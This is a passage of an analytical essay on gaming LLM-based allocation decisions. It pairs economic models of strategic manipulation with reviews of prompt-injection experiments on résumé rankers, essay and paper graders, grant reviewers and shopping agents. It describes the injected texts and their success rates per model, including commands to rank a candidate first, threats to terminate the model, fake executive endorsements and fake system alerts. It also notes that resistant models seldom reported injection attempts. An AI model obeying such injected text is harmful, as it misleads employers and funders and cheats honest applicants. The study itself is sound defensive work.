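Applicants may not all plead if pleading is costly. Suppose a plea costs a fraction k of what the grant is worth to an applicant. Farid can't win even with a plea, so he doesn't make one. Elena gains from pleading only if Dev doesn't plead, and Dev needs to plead only if Elena does. If either of them always pleaded or never pleaded, the other's best response would make that choice a mistake. In equilibrium, Dev pleads with probability 1 − k and Elena with probability k, and at those rates a plea gains each of them, on average, exactly what it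 costs. If k is 0.1, Dev pleads 90% of the time and Elena 10%, so most of the wasted effort is Dev's, spent defending a lead he already has. Elena wins only when she pleads and he doesn't, which happens 1% of the time.

This equilibrium assumes that both of them know the plea works. If only Elena knows, she pleads every time and wins.

The employees in Milgrom's model spend time trying to influence decisions, whereas an applicant whose chatbot writes the plea spends almost none. As k approaches zero in the example, the waste disappears, and Elena's chance of winning also disappears if Dev knows about the plea too. When text takes little effort to produce, wasted effort therefore matters less to the charity, and unequal knowledge of the plea matters more. The charity could still use Milgrom's remedy by letting a fixed rule, instead of the language model, decide between applicants whose verified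 scores are a few points apart.

### Strategic classification

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school used this pattern to choose its pupils, parents could fill their attics with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce gaming, meaning methods that give someone an unintended advantage without dishonesty or rule-breaking. Elena's plea fits that definition.

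One model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, which labels every possible set of data +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A Contestant whose true data are x may then present y instead, at a cost c(x, y) that both sides know. Acceptance raises her payoff from −1 to +1, so she will change her data to gain acceptance if the cost is below 2. The Jury wants to label her true data correctly, whatever she presents.

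The Jury can get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy if the cost is what Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, every presentation has a price, g, and the Contestant pays only the difference:

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}

The Jury's best rule is then to accept every presentation above a certain price. If a book costs 0.05, for example, a family might be willing to buy up to 39 books to get a child into a school. A school that wants children from homes with more than 60 books should then set the bar at 100. A family with 70 books buys another 30 for 1.50 and gets in, while a family with 50 doesn't try because it would have to spend 2.50. The school gets every decision right, but families with 61 to 99 books have to buy some they don't want.

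The proof implies that when wording is free, the Jury can be content-invariant without losing accuracy. Whatever set of presentations the Jury accepts, each Contestant who wants to get in will pick the cheapest one in the set. Exactly the same people would get in if the Jury accepted every presentation that costs at least as much as that one, so the Jury can decide on price alone. Adding praise to an application costs nothing, so it doesn't change the result under such a rule.

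With other kinds of cost, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, even when the Jury knows the right label for everyone and the costs behave like distances. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can reliably find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs of gaming was only roughly right. But a spammer who deletes a malware link to pass a filter defeats the purpose of the message, whereas an applicant who adds a plea can still say everything else she wanted to say.

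A charity that uses a commercial language model also has less control than the Jury, which chooses its classifier freely. The charity only writes the instructions. The model's training largely determines how it scores applications, and the provider may change the model in an update. Keeping the instructions secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from past decisions. An applicant who guesses which model the charity uses can also test drafts on it.

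### Less weight on data that applicants can manipulate

If the charity can't stop applicants from polishing their letters, it can still decide how much the letters count. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can manipulate. Each agent in their model has a natural action η, which is what the data would show if nothing depended on them, and a gaming ability a. For a website, η is its real relevance to a search, and a reflects how easily its owner can optimise it for search engines. The designer sees only

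x = η + mβa

and sets the allocation at βx + β₀, aiming to get as close as possible to η. The weight on the data is β, and m measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. As the formula shows, agents manipulate more when the weight is higher.

A naive designer studies data from before the rule existed, when x equalled η, and sets the weight β at 1. Agents respond by manipulating x, which makes the data less informative, and the designer adjusts the weight until it fits the new data. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the weight settles at 0.7. They prove that the designer should set it lower still, for example at 0.6.

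The table applies their equations to a simple case in which the natural action has a variance of 1, gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, and m is set so that the end point is 0.7.

| Weight β | Weight that the resulting data would justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the weight slightly below 0.7 reduces accuracy very little, because 0.7 was the best use of the data and small departures from a best choice do little harm. The lower weight also leads applicants to manipulate less, which improves the data. But the designer has to stick to it. Once the applications have arrived, 0.76 would give better decisions, and if applicants expect the designer to raise the weight, they will manipulate accordingly.

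The error comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If everyone had the same ability, as when all three applicants gain 3 points, x would equal η plus a constant, which the designer could subtract. When only Elena knows how to plead, a high score may reflect need or skill at pleading, and the charity can't tell which.

The charity can change the ranking by reducing the weight of the letter relative to the verified need. Multiplying everyone's total score by 0.6 would not change it. If a plea's 3 points count at a weight of 0.7, Elena gets 68 + 2.1 = 70.1 and still beats Dev's 70. At 0.6, she gets 69.8 and loses.

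A model that reads the whole application and returns a single score has no such weight to adjust. The charity can tell the model to discount emotional appeals, but won't know how much it does so. To set the weight, the charity would have to score the letter and the facts separately and combine the two scores itself. Even then, lowering the weight may not reduce manipulation, which is one of the benefits Frankel and Kartik describe. Their agents manipulate less when the weight falls because manipulation costs them something. If pleading is free, applicants will plead as hard as they can at any weight above zero, so a lower weight reduces the effect of pleading on the score but doesn't improve the letters.

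Competition can also discourage decision-makers from giving less weight to information that applicants can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik note that a single bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, and they suggest that government intervention or collusion could lead banks to give the data less weight. An employer who discounts cover letters could face the same disadvantage if rival employers hire on them. A charity with no competitors has more freedom to discount what applicants write.

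### Allocation without prices when faking has a cost

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for rules that give nobody a reason to fake, in settings where the organisation can't charge for the prize. Each agent has a natural score s and can produce a different score t at a cost c(t|s), on a scale where the prize is worth 1. Anyone who shows a score of t receives the prize with probability α(t). The rule is falsification-proof exactly when

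α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s)

for every pair of scores, meaning that no fake raises the chance of winning by more than it costs.

A simple cut-off fails this test. If the charity funds everyone who scores at least 68, and faking costs 0.05 a point, Farid can raise his score from 60 to 68 for 0.40 and be certain of a grant. Under a falsification-proof rule, the chance of a grant can rise by at most 5 percentage points for each point of score. For example, it could rise steadily from zero at 58 to certainty at 78. Dev would then have a 60% chance, Elena 50% and Farid 10%. Farid could match Dev's chance by faking 10 points, but this would cost him 0.50, as much as he would gain.

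A falsification-proof rule sometimes turns down a needy applicant and funds a less needy one. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the resulting loss the price of honesty and compare it with what agents save by not faking. They make this comparison for cases where faking has economies of scale, such as software that cheats an emissions test and costs little to reuse once written. In these cases, every agent, whatever their natural score, does better under the best falsification-proof rule than under the rule that picks winners most accurately. The falsification-proof rule can benefit agents greatly while losing very little accuracy.

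The paper also counts harm to people outside the contest. It cites a German scandal in which transplant providers manipulated the allocation of livers, after which organ donations fell by 20% to 40%. The case for a falsification-proof rule is stronger if the designer cares about such harm or about the agents' own welfare, if faking is expensive, and if the score is a poor predictor of how much good the prize would do.

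The cost of faking can include expected penalties. If the charity catches one applicant in ten who hides text, and the punishment is as bad as losing two grants, the expected penalty is equivalent to losing 0.20 grants. Hiding text is then worthwhile only if it raises the applicant's chance of a grant by more than 20 percentage points. A visible plea breaks no rule, so it carries no penalty, and with a chatbot it takes no effort. Its cost is close to zero, so the falsification-proof condition requires that it make almost no difference to the result. *Score-based mechanisms*, an earlier paper by the same economists, finds that in several important settings the best mechanism for approval decisions uses only evidence that is costly to falsify.

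Perez-Richet and Skreta focus on prizes that need not run out, such as certificates, and treat a limited supply as an extension. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) focuses on competition for scarce items. Its examples include companies that create shell firms to exaggerate their capacity in public tenders, and researchers who inflate their claims to win funding. In the model, n agents compete for k identical items, and each can inflate a signal at a constant cost per point. The principal wants to give the items to the agents with the highest true quality, but also cares about the agents' welfare, which is reduced by the effort they waste.

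The best rule divides the range of quality into bands. In some bands the principal ranks agents strictly, either because nobody there would gain by inflating or because an accurate ranking is worth the effort agents spend on inflation. In other bands the principal partly randomises, so that better agents still have better odds but a little inflation is not worth the effort. A weak incentive to inflate is never best, so the principal should either remove the incentive completely or let agents compete in full.

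Which applicants the principal randomises among depends on how scarce the items are. If a large share of applicants get one, as with public housing, the principal randomises among those near the cut-off. If a single grant attracts a very large field, the best rule is close to a contest in which the highest signal wins. The principal still does better by randomising among the very best applicants, because they are almost equally deserving and would otherwise spend the most trying to beat each other.

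A cruder version of this would protect the charity from Elena's plea. The charity could draw lots among all applicants within 5 points of the top score. Dev and Elena, with 70 and 68 points, would both be in the draw. They would both still be in it if Elena's plea raised her score to 71, so she would gain nothing by pleading. Someone with 64 points could get into the draw if a plea raised her score to 67, but she would gain only a one-in-three chance of the grant.

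Li and Qiu assume that a point of inflation costs every agent the same. This assumption matters most in the bands where agents compete in full, because the better agent needs less inflation to reach any given signal. When a language model scores the letters, a fluent writer or someone who knows the model's habits may gain 3 points at no cost, while a stronger applicant can't gain them no matter how much they spend. The contest then no longer reliably picks the better applicant, although a lottery among near-equals still limits how much the writer can benefit.

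### Natural-language mechanisms and paid advice

In all these models, applicants manipulate a score or a set of data, and the designer chooses a rule for using it. In a natural-language mechanism, people submit free text and a language model interprets it. Della Penna showed in 2024 that, under strong conditions, one model can read everyone's reports and directly determine both the outcome and the payments. The model has to be accurate, and the participants' information has to overlap, so that the outcome doesn't depend on any one report.

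*Beyond Self-Resolution*, his July 2026 preprint on paid advice, accepts that result but identifies a drawback in the overlap. When a mechanism follows the majority of a group of advisers and pays all of them according to its decision and the outcome, one adviser's report changes the decision only if the others are evenly split. If each adviser knows the right answer with 80% reliability, honesty is therefore worth at most 0.32 of the range between the lowest and highest pay in a group of three, and at most 0.026 in a group of eleven, where even a small outside interest could outweigh it. If each adviser's pay depends instead on whether he agrees with the majority of the others, honesty is worth 0.36 of the range in a group of three and about 0.58 in a group of eleven.

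This is why Della Penna wants an adviser's report to inform the decision but not to affect the grade, or label, that sets the adviser's pay. In his example, a company is choosing a provider to move a software system. The providers' reports help the company choose, while hidden tests and later audits determine what the chosen provider earns.

Language models make this separation hard to achieve perfectly. Della Penna's sufficient condition for honest advice, γ > D + 2Lε, limits how large the failure can be. The truthful margin γ and the outside interest D are both worst cases: the least that honesty could gain the adviser in pay when he can't influence the label, and the most that he could gain, apart from his pay, by changing the decision. The other two terms have exact definitions as well:

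- Leakage, ε, is the largest gap between the probabilities of the actual label and those of a reference label that the adviser's report can't affect. For a pass-or-fail label, ε = 0.08 means that the chance of a pass is never more than 8 percentage points off.
- Label sensitivity, L, is the most that the adviser's pay can vary with the label. If pay runs from 0 to 1, L is at most 1.

Leakage can lower an honest adviser's expected pay by up to Lε and raise a dishonest adviser's by up to Lε. The advantage of honesty, which is γ without leakage, is therefore at least γ − 2Lε with it. Honest advice remains the best choice if γ − 2Lε is greater than D.

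With γ = 0.30, D = 0.10 and L = 1, leakage has to stay below 0.10. At 0.08, the remaining advantage is 0.14, which is more than D. At 0.12, it is 0.06, and the guarantee no longer holds. The adviser might still be honest, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but Della Penna constructs cases in which leakage reduces the advantage by the full 2Lε.

Higher pay can make up for some leakage. At ε = 0.12, multiplying all payments by more than 1.67 raises the advantage of honesty above 0.10 again. But once leakage reaches 0.15, no increase in pay restores the guarantee, because the possible gain from manipulating the label grows as fast as the reward for honesty. Random audits can also help, by reducing the effective leakage. If leakage is 0.20, using the reference label in just over half of all cases, chosen unpredictably, brings the effective leakage below 0.10.

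An organisation also has to know how large its leakage is. Tests can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but when the label can take many values, no realistic number of tests can show that leakage is small. That guarantee has to come from the system's design. Della Penna suggests adding calibrated noise to the evaluation so that no single report can change the evaluation's probabilities by much.

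A job applicant, like a grant applicant, cares about the decision itself, so all this helps the employer much less. If the job is worth 1 to her on the scale where γ is 0.30, the condition fails even with no leakage. The employer would have to pay her more for describing herself accurately than the job is worth to her.

A supplier is a better fit, because the buyer can tie payment to tests that the supplier can't influence. But Della Penna points out that a supplier's contract may become more valuable as the buyer's budget grows, in which case D rises with the payments and paying more doesn't help. His single-author preprint consists of theorems and proposed experiments, so nobody has yet shown how large ε is for a real language model that reads suppliers' bids.

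## Experiments with injected text in résumés, essays and grant proposals

Elena's 3-point gain from her plea was an assumption. To measure how a passage affects a real model's evaluation, researchers give the model the same application with and without the passage and compare the results. A consistent difference is a failure of content invariance.

The experiments cover résumés, student essays and research papers. Most test instruction injection, and a few test persuasive text. Researchers have paid less attention to data injection, although Zhang and colleagues found that real résumés contained it far more often than commands.

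### Ten résumés for one job

Baxi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini (2024) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) a real advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés, and asked each model to rank the candidates from strongest to weakest with no ties. The advertisement required at least five years of experience. In one pool, all ten candidates had exactly five years. In a mixed pool, half had five years and half had ten. The résumés followed a single template, and the researchers shuffled their order in every round.

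They then added one sentence near the top or bottom of one résumé. One version was persuasive text that praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The other was an instruction injection that told the model to place this candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumés contained. The models received plain text, so the results apply equally to visible and hidden sentences.

The study uses two measures. If a candidate is ranked b in a given round without the sentence and a with it, the rank gain for that round is b − a, so moving from seventh place to third is a gain of 4. The reported figure is the average over R rounds:

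Δ = (1/R) Σ (bᵣ − aᵣ)

The success rate is the share of rounds with a gain above zero, however small. R was 100 when one candidate had the sentence and 30 when several did.

These are the results for a single injector among ten equally experienced candidates:

| Model | Added sentence | Mean rank gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.158 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.086 | 85.4% |
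| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.638 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.364 | 59.7% |

An average gain of four places is close to the maximum. The places from 1 to 10 average 5.5, so if each candidate takes a turn with the injected sentence, the average gain can't exceed 4.5, even if the candidate with the sentence always comes first. The success rate can't exceed 90%, because one candidate in ten would have come first anyway and can't rise. DeepSeek ranked the candidate with the sentence 1.3 on average.

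The candidates were equally experienced, so the model had to break the tie somehow, and the employer loses little if a sentence of praise decides it. The other nine candidates lose more, because they no longer have an equal chance of being ranked first.

GPT-4o-mini largely ignored praise, which moved candidates up in only 7.4% of rounds. For the mean gain across all rounds to reach 0.638 places, candidates must have risen by an average of at least 8.6 places in those few rounds, where the largest possible rise was 9. Most of them must therefore have gone from last place to first. It is unclear why praise rarely worked but had such a large effect when it did. The instruction moved candidates up in most rounds, so this model's resistance to praise does not predict how it responds to commands.

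### Weaker candidates against stronger ones

The mixed pool is a harder test, because the model has a reason to prefer some candidates. Again, only one candidate at a time had the added sentence:

| Model | Injecting candidate | Gain from praise | Success | Gain from instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 years' experience | 1.456 | 59.2% | 1.964 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 years' experience | 3.038 | 41.0% | 6.496 | 93.2% |
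| GPT-4o-mini | 10 years' experience | 0.112 | 13.6% | 1.028 | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 years' experience | −0.044 | 6.8% | 2.636 | 45.6% |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that less experienced candidates can "occasionally" outrank more experienced ones, but their results for DeepSeek suggest that this happens much more often. Each figure in the table is probably an average of 500 results, from five candidates in 100 rounds each. The paper doesn't state this outright, but every gain is a multiple of 0.002 and every success rate a multiple of 0.2%, as they would be if averaged over 500 results.

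On that reading, the five weaker candidates averaged eighth place or better without the sentence, because the bottom five places average 8. A gain of 6.496 places then brings the injecting candidate's average to about 1.5 or better. To average 1.5, a candidate has to come first in at least about half of the rounds and in the top three in at least 83% of them. An employer interviewing three people would have met a candidate with five years of experience instead of one with ten in most rounds.

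Praise alone also had more effect than "occasionally" suggests. DeepSeek moved the praised weaker candidate up in 41% of rounds, by an average of at least 7.4 places in those rounds. No candidate starts below tenth, so these candidates finished at 2.6 or better on average. "Occasionally" fairly describes GPT-4o-mini's response to praise, but not DeepSeek's response to either injected sentence.

Baxi and colleagues also conclude that differences in quality weaken injection on average, which is true of praise. With DeepSeek, the average gain from praise across both groups falls from 4.16 places in the equal pool to 2.25 in the mixed one. But the gain from the instruction rises from 4.09 to 4.23, so the stronger candidates' extra experience did not protect them. Their own gains from injecting look small only because they have little room to rise. If they hold the top five places, their average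 rank is third, so they can gain at most two places on average, and with DeepSeek they gained 1.964.

An appendix gives significance tests for the difference between the two groups, but the numbers labeled as t statistics, −1.582 and 18.2, are the gaps between the groups in mean gain and in success rate. Readers therefore can't check the tests from the paper.

The researchers varied years of experience because they are easy to change in a synthetic résumé without changing anything else. But years of experience don't measure skills, certificates, the relevance of past projects, or how well a candidate did the work. Both groups also met the advertised minimum, including the candidates with five years of experience, so the experiment doesn't show whether one sentence could help an unqualified applicant beat a qualified one. Real résumés also differ in many ways at once. A model might give those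 differences more weight than a number of years, or flattering language might influence it more when the evidence is harder to compare.

The researchers present the results as evidence of how the effect arises, not as an estimate of its size in other settings. They tested one job, one prompt, ten candidates and two short sentences, on models that were no longer new when the paper appeared in July 2026.

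### When many candidates add the same sentence

In the multi-injection experiments, the researchers repeated the test with every possible group of injectors. There are 252 such groups for five injectors among ten candidates, so they cut the number of rounds to 30. With DeepSeek, both the rank gain and the success rate fell steadily as more candidates injected text, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% of them did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline with the injected instruction. Injected praise had little effect on that model even with few injectors, so there was little room for a decline.

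Much of the decline is arithmetic, since there is only one first place. Suppose the model moves all k injectors above everyone else. They then share the top k places, which average (k + 1)/2, so their mean gain is

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

An injector gains an average of 4.5 places when only one of ten candidates injects text, 2.5 when five do, 1 when eight do and none when all ten do. With k injectors, each honest candidate falls k/2 places on average. One injector moves the other nine down half a place each, and five move the remaining five down 2.5 places each. Baxi and colleagues did not measure these losses, but the losses follow from any complete ranking without ties.

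But competition for places doesn't explain why the success rate approached zero. If the model had moved the eight résumés with the sentence above the other two and otherwise kept its original order, about two thirds of the eight would have risen by at least one place. A rate near zero suggests that the model stopped ranking résumés higher for the sentence once most of them contained it. This is plausible because the model processed all ten together and could detect that the sentence was common, which a model that scores each résumé separately can't do.

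Hidden injections lose their advantage when many applicants use them, but this offers little protection while they are rare. Zhang and colleagues found them in roughly 1% of real résumés, so a pool of ten would usually contain none, and an applicant who added one would rarely compete against another who had. Ordinary praise is presumably much more common, and may already have lost most of its advantage where a model compares candidates side by side.

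In the mixed pool, the researchers let only one experience group inject text at a time. The benefit of praise was small and faded quickly. The instruction gave the less experienced group larger gains at first, but these also shrank as more of its members used it. The researchers did not test both groups injecting text at once.

### Labels for individual qualifications

The job-search company Indeed labels how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means that nothing in the résumé shows or implies that the candidate meets the criterion. In a September 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy examined whether added text could make a language model overstate how well a candidate meets such criteria.

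Each experiment inserted one passage three times between a résumé's work history and its education section. All experiments used the same 50 pairs of jobs and candidates, with 485 criteria in total, and compared the share of 0 labels with and without the passage. The attack counted as a success if the passage lowered that share by a statistically significant amount. The 1,200 experiments covered every combination of ten passages, five OpenAI models and 24 prompt setups. Some prompts included warnings about manipulation, and others had no protection.

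| Model (2025) | Successful attacks, all prompts | With the best prompt | With the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of experiments. The 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini means that about half of the combinations of passage and prompt had a clear effect across the 50 pairs, not that half of all applicants would have succeeded.

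Attacks with a 0% success rate may still have some effect, because Akdemir and Levy applied a strict correction for the number of tests they ran. About a third of the labels in their full dataset were 0 before any attack. If that also holds for the 50 pairs, and the correction covers all 1,200 comparisons, the share of 0 labels has to fall by about 11 percentage points before an attack counts as successful. A passage that removed a tenth of a candidate's 0 labels would count as a failure, though it could still determine who makes a shortlist.

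The prompt mattered as much as the model. All ten passages succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini under its worst prompt, and none did under its best. The most effective defense overall put the résumé in a marked block and told the model, just before and after it, that the candidate was attempting manipulation. Akdemir and Levy have yet to measure how such warnings affect the overall quality of the labels, including those for honest candidates.

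The passages' success rates varied widely. A claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, and a threat to terminate the model succeeded in 38.3%. A plain command to ignore the instructions and rate the candidate highly succeeded in only 16.7%. Among the appeals to pity, one about a struggling single parent succeeded in 30.8%, one about serious illness in 11.7%, and one about a charity in 8.3%.

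Claimed authority therefore looks stronger than pity, but the comparison rests on a few passages. The appeals to pity also said the candidate was well qualified, while the passage about the chief executive told the model to disregard its instructions and demanded a favourable verdict. The experiment can't separate the effect of the appeal from that of the command or the exact wording.

If injected text leads a model to record wrongly that a candidate has a skill, the next stage of the system receives that record as fact, even if the résumé never names the skill. Each label depends on only one résumé, so if every applicant injected text successfully, all of them would appear to meet every criterion and the labels would no longer help the employer choose.

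### Essays and papers graded against a rubric

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), an April report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested newer models on a different task. The models graded 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality, for a maximum of 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for grades to rise.

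The report defines prompt injection as hidden instructions in the document that the model is grading. The researchers tested two versions, a one-sentence request for full points and a long paragraph presented as overriding all earlier instructions. They placed each version at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, and also had the models grade every paper without an injection. With ten repetitions per paper, each model produced about 1,440 gradings in each of the seven conditions.

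GPT-4o mini inflated its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average, or about 2 points out of 10. The long paragraph was up to six times as effective as the single sentence. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed with any version, and GPT-5.2's shifted slightly in some conditions, whether or not it reasoned before answering. The long paragraph raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores for research papers by more than 10 percentage points when it came at the beginning or in the middle, but had no effect at the end.

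The average increase, pooled across the three newer model families (all from late 2025), was 2.6 percentage points. Wanjura and colleagues consider this negligible for most grading, and a teacher would probably agree. It matters more to an allocator with a fixed cut-off. On a 100-point scale, it is close to the 3 points that moved Elena ahead of Dev. The increase also varied between models, so an organisation using Gemini 3 Pro on long documents would have more reason to worry than one using Claude Opus 4.5.

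Models that resisted the injection almost never mentioned it. The newer models acknowledged an injection attempt in only 1.4% of gradings. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, did so in 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never did. Models mentioned the long paragraph in 0.6% of cases and the short sentence in 2.3%, possibly because the long paragraph told them not to mention it. Even 2.3% is far too low to rely on for detection, so an employer with a resistant model may get accurate scores and never learn which applicants tried to cheat. Wanjura and colleagues recommend having a separate model review the transcripts when the stakes are high.

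The attacks were simple and not tuned to a particular model. The results are good evidence that an applicant who copies a crude command from the internet will usually fail against a strong recent model. They are weaker evidence about an applicant who can test many versions on the same model before submitting.

### Grant proposals and AI-assisted peer review

No published experiment appears to have added manipulative text to grant proposals and measured the effect on a model's scores. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists hidden instructions among the threats to a funding agency and proposes a system to screen for and log them, but reports no test of the system.

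Real proposals are hard to obtain because they contain unpublished ideas and personal data. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, used six computer-science proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British funder. Instead of persuasive text, they planted flaws, such as an inflated budget, missing key staff or an unexplained acronym, then checked whether the model's review criticised the change. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, as the reviewer in three arrangements.

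The reviews identified only 21.2% of the planted flaws. Detection was highest, at about 41%, for mismatches between a proposal and the funding call, which the researchers created by altering the call rather than the proposal. It was about 6% for problems of clarity, and no review identified the changes to acronyms. This seems to be because the model could work out what the writer meant and didn't treat the need to do so as a flaw.

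Scores also varied between runs. When the model read the whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variance in its scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals. Reviewing the proposal section by section raised this share to 50%. Using a panel of five simulated reviewers, each with a different outlook, cost much more and lowered it to 11%.

With the whole-proposal method, repeated scores for the same text had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a six-point scale. If a persuasive passage added 0.3 points and the errors were roughly normal, an applicant's chance of outscoring an equally good rival would rise from 50% to about 59%. A single pair of scores would not reveal the effect. Thorne and colleagues did not test such a passage. Their results do show that resistance to wording isn't enough, because a reviewer who ignored everything in a proposal would be completely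 unaffected by its wording but useless to the funder.

The closest evidence on injection comes from reviews of scientific papers, where some authors have hidden instructions in real manuscripts. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review each of 898 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction asking for a positive review. A human reader saw harmless words in place of the instruction.

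They focused on papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, and counted how many reached at least 8 with the instruction. These are the shares for six of the models:

| Model (version date) | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
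| Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

The newest model in the test was among the most vulnerable, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance. Small size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability either, since GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, promoted no papers. The developer's training seems to matter more, though the study can't show which part of it.

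The shares somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models. Gemini 3 Flash initially scored only about 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, and many of those were probably close to the threshold. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of them below 8, so its papers may have needed larger increases to reach that threshold. Counting any increase avoids most of this problem, and the gap is still large. Scores rose for 73% to 74% of the low-scoring papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for 7% to 13% with GPT-5.4. Some of GPT-5.4's increases may be ordinary variation between runs.

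Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote fewer negative comments on 30% to 41% of low-scoring papers when the instruction was added. The instruction may have softened the criticism without changing the score. The drop could also be chance variation, because two reviews of an unchanged paper would differ in length and tone, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the number of negative comments rose.

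The effect of the instruction's position contradicts the Wharton results. Wanjura and colleagues found that an instruction at the end of the paper worked best with Gemini 3 Flash, promoting 87% of the low-scoring papers, but they found no effect from that position with Gemini 3 Pro. Checking only one part of a document would therefore be a poor defence, even for an organisation that uses only one developer's models.

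How a system divides the work among several models may also matter. In a test reported in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers injected an instruction into 50 rejected papers and ran them through several review systems. *Beyond Imitation* suggests that the scores from one system, AI Reviewer, changed little partly because the model that combines its reviews never receives the injected text. AgentReview's scores also barely changed, but probably because it gives nearly every paper between 4 and 6. *Beyond Imitation*'s own system had the smallest average change, but the standard deviation was 1.85 to 2.46 points, so some papers' scores changed a great deal.

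These results apply only partly to grants. Reviewers can compare a paper's claims with its data, but they have less to check a grant proposal against because the work has not been done yet, so persuasive writing probably has more influence. Grant reviewers also assess budgets, staff and value for money, and they usually know who the applicants are. A conference can accept another good paper more easily than a funder can find money for another project, so a small change in one applicant's score may harm a rival more in a grant competition.

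Experiments with hidden commands also test only a small part of what a grant writer might do. Funders can search a file for hidden text, but they can't screen out persuasion, because every proposal is supposed to make a case for itself. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) claims in its full title that authors can game AI peer review through changes in presentation alone. If the same is true of grant proposals, funders who remove hidden text will still face the harder problem of deciding which improvements in presentation deserve a higher score.

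## Experiments with agents that choose suppliers and make purchases

Researchers can often work out which supplier a buyer should choose, whereas they can rarely say which grant proposal deserves the highest score. If three suppliers offer the same service, the cheapest one that meets the requirements should win, however its offer is worded. An experiment can then show whether a supplier's text led the model to a worse choice, not just a different one.

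An agent that spends money can also cause harm through unauthorised actions, such as paying the wrong account or signing a contract that nobody approved. A company can limit this by having a person confirm every payment. That check is less effective against a bad choice of supplier, because the person sees a real company, a plausible price and a recommendation. Bad choices are the relevant harm for a model that allocates contracts, but several of the experiments below also measured unauthorised actions.

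### A simulated market of restaurants and contractors

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built two markets where language models acted for both customers and businesses. Each customer had an agent that searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order. Each business had an agent that answered questions and made offers. The team, mostly from Microsoft, invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one market and home-improvement contractors in the other.

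Customers wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. A customer's gain from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the items she wanted, and F is 1 if the business provided everything and 0 if anything was missing. If the average price was $10, a customer who paid $9 at a suitable restaurant gained $11. At a restaurant without the parking she needed, she lost $9. The researchers told each assistant to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

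They then added manipulative text to a business's description, which assistants saw in their search results. There were five tactics:

- False credentials: invented awards and certificates.
- Social proof: invented reviews and claims of popularity.
- Loss aversion: warnings that rivals were unsafe or a waste of money.
- Weaker prompt injection: a fake system instruction to choose this business every time.
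- Stronger prompt injection: a fake emergency alert claiming that rivals were closed or under investigation, with an order not to contact them.

Bansal and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for text that imitates system instructions. Their definition is much narrower than the one in the résumé-ranking study, which also counted praise as prompt injection.

| Model | Credentials, social proof and loss aversion | Prompt injection |
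|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
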